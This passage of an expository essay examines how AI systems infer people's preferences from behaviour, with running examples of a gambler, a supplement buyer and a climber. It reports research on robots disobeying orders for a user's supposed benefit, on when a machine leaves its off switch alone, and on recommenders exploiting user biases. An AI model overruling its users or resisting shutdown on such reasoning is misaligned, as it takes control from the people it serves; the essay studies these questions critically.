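| Predicted share of evenings spent gambling | 70% | 70% |
| Evenings that count as errors | The 3 when he saved | The 7 when he gambled |

Both models give these ten evenings the same probability, so no statistical test on them could favour either column. Which evenings count as errors depends on the model of human error, which is the assumption about how far and in what way people's choices depart from what they want.

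Even a learner that assumes the right amount of present bias could not have worked out that the pleasure is worth 4 and the loss 6. If P is the pleasure and L the later loss, it can infer from Ben's record only that P − L/2 = 1. The true value of gambling, P − L, is therefore 1 − L/2, which is negative only if L is more than 2. The assistant might get the size of the loss in pounds from his bank statements, but someone would still have to say how many pounds of debt outweigh an evening's fun.

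Choices that Ben makes well in advance would help distinguish the two models. The pleasure is then also in the future, so he halves that too and perceives a net value of 2 − 3 = −1. The model with present bias predicts that he will choose to gamble only 30 per cent of the time, while the model with random error alone predicts 70 per cent no matter when he decides. The cap he set last month is therefore some evidence of present bias. But he may have set it in a gloomy week after an unusual loss, in which case last month's choice was the distorted one, or he may have changed his mind since.

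*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that anyone using IRL must assume or estimate how much a person discounts the future, and that shifts in this discounting over time frustrate attempts to learn the person's "true" objective. It suggests that an AI adviser might usefully help correct such inconsistencies. But calling −2 the true value assumes that Ben's view from a distance has more authority than his view tonight.

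### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that the ambiguity in Ben's case arises with any behaviour, not only with ten evenings of it or with present bias. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which covers everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her reasoning and her biases. Putting R into p gives her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible state. They assume the learner already knows the whole policy, so it could learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

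Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. Everything Ben does is therefore compatible with his wanting to save, to gamble, or to lose his money as fast as he can.

This leaves a system that acts for a person with little protection against being wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Regret is the gap between the value the person could have had and the value they get.

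Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the theorem is unsurprising, because it puts no restriction on planners. Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many curves fit a set of points, and they pick a simple one. The obvious reply to the theorem is that a learner should likewise prefer the simplest account of a person's behaviour, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

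The paper's main argument is against this reply. Any planner and reward that fit Ben's policy also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can turn it into several absurd accounts of Ben with only a few more lines of code:

- Ben wants nothing, and his planner produces his behaviour anyway. He has made no errors, because no outcome is better for him than any other.
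- Ben wants, at each moment, to do exactly what he does. He has made no errors on this account either.
- Ben wants, at each moment, to avoid doing what he does, and his planner always picks the worst option. Everything he has ever done was an error.

All of these accounts are about as simple as possible, so a preference for simplicity won't exclude them. It also won't help us distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. Suppose a friend of Ben's says that Ben wants to keep his savings but present bias gets in the way. If we reverse the sign of every reward in that account and have the planner reverse it back, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly longer. But in the new account, Ben wants to lose his savings and his present bias helps him do so.

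Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this but can't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong each one is and where it applies. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Ideas about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so any account contains details that the policy doesn't determine. If they are wrong about the sensible account being more complex, the mirror image is still as simple as the original, so the learner still can't tell whether Ben wants to keep his savings.

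The argument depends on which programming language is used to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ben is a single character and the absurd ones run to many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, and an opponent could object that this is also a judgement. But a developer would already have to know which account was sensible to design such a language.

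People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine make such judgements. An assistant can therefore have good grounds for calling Ben's gambling an error, but some of those grounds must come from outside the record of his behaviour.

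### Judging a stranger's lunch

Evans and colleagues wrote assumptions of this kind into a program and compared its conclusions with people's. They kept the noisy-choice model but added false beliefs and present bias. To model present bias, the program divides an outcome's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1, a delay of one step halves the value, as in Ben's case, and longer delays reduce it further.

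The program tracks a simulated person walking across a grid to lunch. She would rather eat at a vegetarian cafe, but donuts tempt her when she gets close to them. If she is "naive", she doesn't foresee this, so she takes the shortest path to the cafe and goes into a donut shop on the way. If she is "sophisticated", she expects to give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Ben's cap looks like a similar precaution, set because he foresaw how he would act tonight.

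The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, present bias and noise. It scores each combination by multiplying how plausible the combination was beforehand by how likely it was to produce the observed walk. More explanations are possible when the program doesn't know what the walker believes. Suppose she heads towards a noodle shop that is closed and ends up at the cafe. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Ana's order is ambiguous in the same way, because she may have held a false belief or been indifferent to the danger. Unless the program knew what she had read, the relative probability it gave these two explanations would depend mostly on how common its developers assumed each to be.

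In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier walks suggesting that she preferred the cafe. When she then ended up at the donut shop, people rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation. When she took the long way round, they preferred the explanation that she was avoiding temptation.

Another 71 people saw one of these walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Their three most common explanations were also the three that the program rated highest.

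In the last experiment, 50 people saw the walker eat donuts twice and go to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the people agreed. A version of the program that did not allow for present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise.

A result of 54 per cent, with a margin of 7 percentage points either way, is hard to distinguish from an even split, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that most people agree with the program. It gives better evidence that people don't simply count choices, since about half rejected the restaurant she visited more often. The experiments compare the program's judgements with those of onlookers about an imaginary walker, so they can show that the program's assumptions resemble people's, but not that either would be right about a real person. Evans and colleagues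 list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### When the model of error is wrong

Economists who study sequences of decisions run into the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future can account for the same behaviour. Researchers therefore have to add restrictions, such as a fixed discount rate. The paper adds that if a restriction is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Similarly, every column of Ben's table fits his choices perfectly, but at least one is wrong about him.

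The learner may have no way to notice when people don't decide in the way its method assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that the method still produces a definite reward function in such cases, but it may not be the person's own. Beliefs are as hard to recover as rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines what an agent believes about how the world works. Whether Ana's order counts as a mistake depends on what she believes about it.

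Similar errors can affect the ratings that developers use to train chat assistants. If people split evenly between two answers, the standard method concludes that the answers are about equally good. But one might contain a serious flaw that is hard to spot. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the difference with a formula:

log-odds of choosing an answer = default + attention × difference in value

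The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. "Attention" is how much of the real difference gets through to the rater.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters lean only slightly towards A over either B or C, because A's advantages are hard to see, but they lean five times as strongly towards B over C. The standard method fits a single set of scores to all three comparisons as closely as possible. With C fixed at 0, the best fit gives A 8/3 and B 10/3, in units of the slight lean, so the method ranks B first.

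Xing proves that more ratings would not fix this, because for any set of scores, some combination of attention and defaults would produce exactly the observed choices. Xing also found more circular preferences than chance would explain among 15,001 votes on pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. No single set of scores can represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The misfit was small, though, and pooling different voters and questions could produce it without any lapse of attention.

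Perhaps the most telling result for gamblers is in *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), which considers a user who learns from experience which of several options pays best but misperceives the payoffs. Suppose that Ben's favourite machine pays out on 20 per cent of plays, and that near misses make him remember a quarter of his losses as wins. He then thinks it pays out on 40 per cent of plays, the real 20 per cent plus a quarter of the other 80. If he misreads every machine in this way, he will choose among them exactly as an unbiased gambler would if they really paid out as often as he thinks.

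An observer who sees only the two gamblers' choices can't tell which of them is biased. In the simulations, every statistical method that Biechy and colleagues tried was right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who could also see the payoffs did much better. An assistant with access to Ben's account could use the payoffs too, but then it would be relying on more than his choices.

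An observer can sometimes learn more by interfering. Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps trying it. In their simulations, the observer could tell the two types apart well after 16 forced failures in a row. A gentler version that left users free to choose took 27 rounds.

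But the test can fail to detect someone like the near-miss gambler, whose misperception doesn't depend on his beliefs, and neither version has been tried with human users. To run the test, Ben's assistant would have to rig his games. The paper says that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. It also says that finding a bias does not by itself make anyone better off.

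Developers can also model error in more detail. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes letting b vary with the context, so that a choice counts for less where bias is likely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with habits, lapses and short-sighted planning, although it studies the choices of language models. Such methods account for uncertainty about a person's errors when estimating what she wants, which is better than ignoring it. But they still have to start with a list of the errors she might be making and some idea of where or how often she makes them.

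### What people say, and what follows from it

The results so far concern a learner that mostly watches. An assistant that people can talk to has other ways to find out what they want, and the simplest is to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She makes the same call with opposite goals, and asking her why she called might reveal which goal she has.

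Speech is behaviour too, though, so the theorem also applies to it. To treat "I wanted the money" as a report of the player's goal, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wanted. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, note that people often don't state what they really want. But the assumption is modest, and people rely on it in almost every conversation. If Ana says she is taking the supplement to stay healthy, few people would object to an assistant that believed her.

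Ben's statements conflict, just as his choices do. Last month he said he wanted to stop gambling, and tonight he says he has changed his mind. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that some normative assumptions could resolve such conflicts, for example by ranking a person's moral values above her tastes or by discounting her unconscious fears. One such assumption would be that what Ben says when calm outranks what he says at the casino. The assistant could ask him which statement should count, but his answer might depend on when it asked.

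Asking has another advantage. To infer what Ben wants by correcting for his present bias, a system has to learn how strong that bias is, and a casino could use the same information to exploit him. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks a daily video and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each user has preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system with information about both got users to finish 77 per cent of the videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that picked the video they would most value made them better off, although they finished only 46 per cent. These results partly reflect the simulation's design, but they illustrate why it may be safer for a system to learn what people value directly than to learn their biases and deduce their values from what they do.

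A system can also infer one value from another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A learner that records only her choices might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. If it also knows why people get vaccines, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu and use that to predict other things about her. This helps in situations where people have never had to choose. We can be confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if we have never seen him near one, because we know that he values his health. An ordinary utility function can't represent this reasoning, because it doesn't record that Miriam wants the vaccine in order to avoid the flu.

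On de Font-Reaulx's account, an outcome's value to a person is what it is worth to her in itself, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose that being well is worth 10 to Ana and being ill is worth 0, and that she thinks the supplement will raise her chance of staying well from 70 to 80 per cent. If she doesn't care about the supplement for its own sake, it is worth 8 − 7 = +1 to her. If taking it with her medicine would actually lower her chance to 40 per cent, replacing her belief with the correct figure gives 4 − 7 = −3. An assistant that reasons this way can identify Ana's mistake without questioning what she ultimately wants.

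That answer assumes that Ana doesn't value the supplement for itself, and that the assistant should go by the true probability rather than the one she believes. Her order doesn't establish either one. Both seem right for Ana, and she could confirm them in a sentence. But de Font-Reaulx leaves the general question open, asking whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly thinks it is nearly harmless.

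Armstrong and Mindermann's challenge seems easier to meet for an assistant based on a language model. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of normative assumptions would be too complex to write by hand. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so it may well interpret Ben's evening as a lapse even if nobody has programmed in a discount rate. Its interpretation would then draw on what many other people regard as a lapse. Those opinions are probably a good guide to drug interactions and a fair one to gambling, but people disagree deeply about whether climbing without a rope is foolish.

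Carla's case also shows a limit to inferring one value from another. An assistant could infer from her wish to stay alive that she has a reason not to climb. But she also values the climb for its own sake, and she has already taken the danger into account in her decision. The assistant would conclude that she was making a mistake if it assumed that the climb was worth nothing in itself, or less to her than she says. It could not get that assumption from her choices or anything she has told it.

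## When would a system that has learned someone's preferences do better by disobeying her?

Suppose Ben's assistant has made its best estimate of what he wants, and he then orders something else. The assistant could treat his order as final, or it could treat it as more evidence about what he wants, which everything else it has learned about him might outweigh. Computer scientists have worked out when disobedience in the second case would leave a person better off, judged by their own preferences.

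### A goal that only the person knows

In ordinary IRL, the learner watches someone who acts as if she were alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in building a helpful robot this way. A robot that adopted the goals of someone who wants coffee every morning would want coffee for itself, but its job is to get coffee for her. And someone who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because she never shows it where she keeps the spare supplies.

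Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. She knows her preferences, but the robot doesn't. It starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and the robot updates its probabilities. Its goal never changes, but it pursues that goal better as it learns about her.

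In one example, a robot helps someone make office supplies. She makes two items while it watches, and then it makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that knew nothing about her tastes beforehand would infer from this that she probably likes paperclips much better, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. She would get 50 from the mixture. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up only 0.04, and a robot that understands why she did it will make the mixture. An observer who thought she was choosing only for herself would count the staple as a mistake, but she made it to show the robot that she values the two items almost equally.

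### When it pays to ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same researchers, uses this kind of game to study when a robot should let a person stop it. Suppose Ben's assistant is considering moving his spare cash into savings. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to him, and a 20 per cent chance that he needs the cash and loses 20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If it asks first and Ben always answers correctly, the money moves only when that helps him, which is worth 8. If he answers wrongly a quarter of the time, asking is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Once he is wrong more than a third of the time, the assistant does better by moving the money without asking. The paper proves the general result that a machine gains by deferring to a person when it is uncertain what she wants and she is good at choosing it. If it were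 certain, any chance of a wrong answer would be a reason not to ask. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of uncertainty and human error, and calls the original game's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider several kinds of limited rationality and still find that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. The original game treats the person's decision as the machine's only source of information about her preferences. An assistant with a record of Ben's choices over many years has another source, and it gains less by asking him as that record makes it more certain of what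 he wants.

### Orders from people who make mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this reasoning to orders. In each round of their model, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a train's price and journey time, and only the human knows the weights. She usually orders the best action but sometimes orders a worse one by mistake, as in the noisy-choice model. The robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

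A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues call the extra reward a robot earns by using its own judgement its autonomy advantage. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does strictly better unless she never errs. This is because it can always choose to obey, and it picks the option with the highest expected reward given all the evidence. As it sees more orders, it comes to follow only the correct ones. Its advantage is eventually larger with people who err more, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less informative.

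Their simulations gave each imaginary person random weights on 10 features and had her order one of 10 actions in every round. The robot adopted whichever weights made her orders most likely. It obeyed most at the start, because some set of weights can nearly always make a single order the best choice. As it learned, it disobeyed more and got better results for her than an obedient robot would have. But these imaginary people made the kind of errors that the robot's model assumed, so the simulations illustrate the theorem without testing whether it applies to real people.

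The advantage can disappear if the robot's model lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose Ben's assistant knows only the price and journey time of three trains:

| | Price | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| Train 1 | £20 | 1 hour |
| Train 2 | £30 | 2 hours |
| Train 3 | £40 | 3 hours |

Ben orders the second train because his brother will be on it. No weights on price and time can make that train better than both of the others. If Ben likes cheap, fast trains, the first is best, and if he likes slow, expensive ones, the third is best. The assistant will therefore put him on the first or the third, however often he asks for the second.

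In the simulations, a robot that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should risk including too many features rather than too few. They were less worried about misjudging how often a person makes mistakes, because the robot in their simulations would take the same actions whatever error rate it assumed.

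They also suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks whether its model could have explained each one separately. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were. But the check catches only orders that the model can't explain. If Ben's brother always took the slowest train, the assistant would conclude that Ben enjoys long journeys, and would pass the check. Similarly, an assistant that knew the price and danger of Carla's trips, but not what climbing means to her, might conclude that she likes danger.

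In a more recent experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well an AI can learn real people's preferences. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of the new choices from the old ones and 71 per cent from the written instructions. Two old choices were enough for it to predict as well as it did from the instructions. When asked whether the AI should use their choices or their instructions to act for them, participants were about as likely to pick the worse option as the better one.

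An assistant that replaced each new choice with its prediction would have reversed about a quarter of them. The experiment can't show whether any of those reversals would have been improvements, because it counts every disagreement as an error by the AI. In a few pairs, one lottery was better on any reasonable view, so overriding a choice of the other would be easier to defend. Ellis and Huang also repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions, so systems already differ in how much weight they give instructions relative to past choices.

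### Overruling Ben's attempt to stop

Suppose an assistant estimates from Ben's past choices that the odds are 9 to 1 that X suits him better than Y, and he now orders Y. If he orders the worse option one time in five, he is four times as likely to order Y when Y is better for him as when X is. The assistant should therefore multiply the odds on Y by four, which leaves odds of 9 to 4 in favour of X, or a probability of about 69 per cent. If either mistake would be equally bad for him, the assistant does better on average by giving him X.

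This is tolerable if X is an aisle seat and Y is a window seat, since Ben may have tapped the wrong button. But the numbers are the same if X is gambling and Y is his first attempt to stop, so an assistant that reasoned this way would have refused to set the spending cap he asked for last month.

Milli and colleagues' robot can only obey or disobey, whereas an assistant could ask Ben whether he meant it. If his yes was as informative as his first request, the odds would move to 9 to 16 and the assistant would set the cap. But a longer record of gambling would be harder to overcome, so the people who had gambled longest would find it hardest to get help in stopping. Suppose the assistant started with even odds and gave each past evening the same weight as tonight's request. Ten evenings of gambling would put the odds at about a million to one against the cap, and Ben would have to ask ten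 times to bring them back to even.

The problem arises partly because the model treats a person's preferences as fixed, so it can interpret a reform only as a slip. A developer could allow for the possibility that Ben has changed. In this example, the assistant would then obey his first request if it estimated a more than one-in-four chance that his past choices no longer showed what he wanted. But the same change would also make it give in to a relapse. If Ben had saved steadily for a year and then asked to gamble, the assistant would resist under the original calculation and let him go ahead under the revised one. To make it accept reforms and resist relapses, someone has to add a reason to treat the two differently, such as that gambling is bad for him.

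The assistant could also consider how much each mistake would harm Ben. It should set the cap, despite the odds, if refusing a real reform would harm him more than 9/4 times as much as blocking an evening's gambling that he really wanted. That is probably true of many gamblers. In this model, though, the size of a harm depends on the person's inferred preferences, and an assistant that had inferred those from years of gambling might conclude that refusing the cap would do Ben little harm.

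Ana's case shows the opposite failure, because her regular orders for the supplement give the assistant no reason to disobey. Carla's record could even put her in danger. If she had climbed without a rope for years, then lost her nerve and asked to cancel the trip, the assistant might keep the booking.

In all these cases, the assistant's reason for disobeying is a prediction that the person would prefer something else. This is a reason of the first kind, about her own ends, and it can be a good one when she has merely made a slip. It isn't a reliable guide to harm, because what people usually choose may be better or worse for them than what they have just asked for. Even if the prediction is very likely to be right, the assistant may not be entitled to overrule a competent adult.

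### Whose preferences is the assistant following?

If an assistant ignores Ben's request for a cap on his gambling, its developer may say it was acting on what he really prefers. But the assistant might instead have been serving a company that profits when he gambles. Someone outside the company can't tell which, because they see only that Ben asked for a cap and the assistant ignored him.

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies economists' methods to the choices an AI makes for someone. He distinguishes alignment, which is how similar the AI's own preferences are to the person's, from compliance, which is how often the AI follows her preferences instead of its own. He assumes that the AI and the person, each choosing alone, would pick options with probabilities proportional to fixed scores, so removing one option never changes the ratio between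 the probabilities of any two others.

Suleymanov gives a numerical example, which we can treat as an assistant choosing restaurants for a diner:

| | The diner's own choices | The assistant's choices for her |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are open | A 1/2, B 1/3, C 1/6 | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 |
| Only A and B are open | A 3/5, B 2/5 | A 7/15, B 8/15 |

The diner picks A and B in the ratio 3 to 2 whether or not C is open. The assistant's ratio shifts from 1 to 1 to 7 to 8, which could not happen if it were following a single set of scores. To find its compliance, we multiply its share for A in the first row by its share for B in the second, and subtract the product of the other two shares:

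(1/3 × 8/15) − (1/3 × 7/15) = 1/45

We then make the same comparison twice more, taking one row from the assistant and the other from the diner, and add the results:

(1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

Dividing 1/45 by 2/45 gives a compliance of one half, meaning the assistant follows the diner's preferences half the time. Subtracting that half from its choices leaves scores of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, so on its own it would rank the restaurants in the reverse of her order.

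If the assistant's choices match the diner's exactly, the method can't show whether the assistant shares her preferences or merely defers to them. The difference matters because an assistant with opposite preferences could do her a lot of harm if it became even slightly less compliant. If an outsider sees only the assistant's choices and there are at least four options, the method can usually recover two sets of preferences and how often the assistant follows each, but not which set is the diner's.

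Suleymanov's paper is theoretical and tests no actual AI. Its assumptions also fit badly with the kind of disobedience that Milli and colleagues recommend. An assistant might rank restaurants just as the diner does but make fewer mistakes, choosing A, B and C in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1 where she chooses them 3 to 2 to 1. Its ratios never shift, and its choices differ from hers, so the method puts its compliance at zero. An outsider would have to look at the recovered ranking to see that the assistant was serving her tastes. An assistant can also go wrong without having competing preferences, by misreading which options are available, and *Choice via AI* (2026) includes this possibility in its model.

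Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred preferences from the decisions of real systems in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave language models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Together, the answers show how the model weighs one kind of error against another. For example, a consistent decision-maker that cannot defer and considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm will diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above one in five.

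The researchers tested GPT-5 (in two settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all now older models. They inferred from each model's decisions how heavily it weighed different errors, and these weights accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of the decisions. When the researchers asked the models how they weighed the errors in general, the answers accounted for only 24 to 58 per cent. An outsider would therefore learn more about an assistant's priorities by studying its decisions than by asking it.

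Yamin and colleagues also told the models what costs to use, as a user might. The models' decisions usually shifted in the direction those costs implied, but some shifted too little, some too much, and a minority in the wrong direction. An assistant with an accurate description of Ben's priorities might still fail to act on it.

The researchers in that experiment supplied the costs, so they knew what the models were supposed to follow. An outsider checking Ben's assistant would have no benchmark like that, because Ben's two requests about the cap conflict.

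## Can a choice be overruled by appeal to what the person really prefers?

When Ben's two requests about the cap conflict, an assistant could try to work out which one reflects what he really prefers, meaning what he would prefer without false beliefs, muddled reasoning or lapses of self-control. If it then refused to lift the cap, its developer could say it was following Ben's own preferences rather than someone else's idea of a good life. This is the most promising way to justify rejecting a choice by appeal to preferences alone. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to correct preferences, but each needs a premise that people's choices don't supply.

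### What Ana would want if she knew

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Gabriel thinks an AI aligned with informed preferences would avoid many errors caused by poor information or reasoning. Ana's order is a clear example of such an error, since she would not want the supplement if she knew about the interaction.

Ana's choices can almost reveal her mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method, proposed by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, for inferring people's beliefs from the bets they take. Suppose Ana can choose between a ticket that pays £100 if the supplement makes her ill and one that pays £100 if a 20-sided die lands on 1. If she chooses the die ticket, and prefers a better chance of £100 to a worse one, she must think that illness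 is less likely than 1 in 20. If 30 per cent of people who combine the two products fall ill, her belief is wrong, and an economist can try to work out what she would have ordered with the correct belief.

But the 30 per cent comes from medical records, and Ana's bets don't show that an assistant should go by that figure instead of her own. Gabriel similarly says that correcting preferences means putting a filter over what we observe, so the approach is "no longer strictly empiricist".

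Both additions are easy to accept in Ana's case, because the assistant can tell her about the interaction and see whether she cancels. If she orders the supplement anyway, it no longer has much reason to think her informed preference differs from her actual one. An appeal to informed preference therefore usually supports giving advice. It supports rejecting a choice mainly when, as on Mill's bridge, there is no time for a warning, such as when a repeat order is due to go out at midnight while Ana is asleep. Holding the order until morning would inconvenience her very little.

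### Carla already knows

Gabriel credits the philosopher David Hume with the point that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself. Knowing how often climbers fall and what happens to them doesn't require Carla to care more about a long life than about the climb. Since she already has the facts and is reasoning well, her informed preference is the one she acts on.

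A critic might reply that Carla can't really be informed. She may know the accident figures without having pictured her mother at the funeral, and like many people she may think she is safer than average. A friend would be right to raise both points. But suppose she has thought about the funeral and accepts the figures for climbers of her ability. If the critic still insists that anyone who grasped the danger would stay at home, his only evidence that she is ignorant is her decision to climb. He is then deciding whether she is informed by whether he finds her ends reasonable.

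He could say openly that some ends are irrational. Gabriel lists Kant, Parfit and Sen among the philosophers who hold, in various forms, that reason applies to ends as well as means. He doubts that this view can guide an AI, because people disagree about whether it is true, and those who accept it agree on little about which ends reason requires. An assistant that relied on such a view might have a reason to refuse to book Carla's trip, but it would be judging her preferences by a standard that didn't come from them.

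### A self who knows everything

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), argued for steering people towards better choices without blocking the worse ones. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics*, points out that it is not obvious any human being could have the preferences this standard requires. The philosopher Peter Railton answers this kind of objection by arguing that an unreachable ideal can still help us approximate what is better or worse for someone. Qizilbash accepts that this would make the objection a problem of measurement, which leaves open how often the people doing the steering would misjudge what is better for someone.

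Even a perfect measurement of what Carla would prefer if fully informed would not show why that preference should overrule her actual choice. Suppose she knew what it would be like to live every life open to her, including as a pianist, a nun or a mother of five, and what every climber who ever fell had felt while falling. With all that knowledge, she might find cliffs dull or be too frightened to go outdoors. It is hard to see why the actual Carla should defer to this informed version of herself any more than to a very well-read stranger.

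We could instead ask what a person's all-knowing self would want for the actual person. This avoids some odd results. An all-knowing Ana has no use for a leaflet about drug interactions, but she would want the actual Ana to read one. Carla's problem remains, though, because the advice still depends on what her all-knowing self cares about. If that self still loves climbing, she may well tell Carla to go. If she no longer does, Carla has reason to wonder whether the advice is meant to improve her own life or the life of someone who doesn't love climbing.

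Small corrections raise this worry much less than large ones. If Ana learned one more fact, she would still be recognisably the same person, and she could tell us within a minute whether the corrected preference is hers.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein, as quoted by Infante and colleagues, aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the arrangement that is best for the customers. To respect the customers' own judgement, she has to know what they would choose without the influence of the display. Economists call the attempt to reconstruct such choices preference purification.

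It is difficult to appeal to what a person really prefers because people's judgements can change with how a choice is presented. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others already had the mug and gave the prices at which they would sell it back. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, so the two groups faced the same options. The median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the students who chose and $7.12 among those who sold. The gap is hard to justify, but the answers don't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

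Thaler and Sunstein sometimes look to people's long-term goals, in what Ostapiuk calls the "New Year's resolution test". Hardly anyone resolves to gamble more next year, so by this test, Ben's cap should stay. But few people resolve to eat more cake either, and that doesn't mean cake adds nothing to their lives. The test relies on the premise that the goals people declare when they take stock of their lives count for more than their choices during the rest of the year.

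Sometimes a professional has to act on a person's corrected preferences because the person can't be asked. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for a doctor whose patient is unconscious but once gave contradictory answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor would estimate how much known biases, such as giving too much weight to losses, affected the answers, and then choose the treatment the patient would favour without those biases. The method assumes that the right way to decide is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability. That is a respectable standard, but the contradictory answers are not evidence that the patient accepts it.

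### A rule that never overrules a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel tried to evaluate choices without first looking for hidden preferences. Roughly, they rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The tea and coffee shopper bought each bundle once when she could have had the other, so this rule ranks neither bundle higher.

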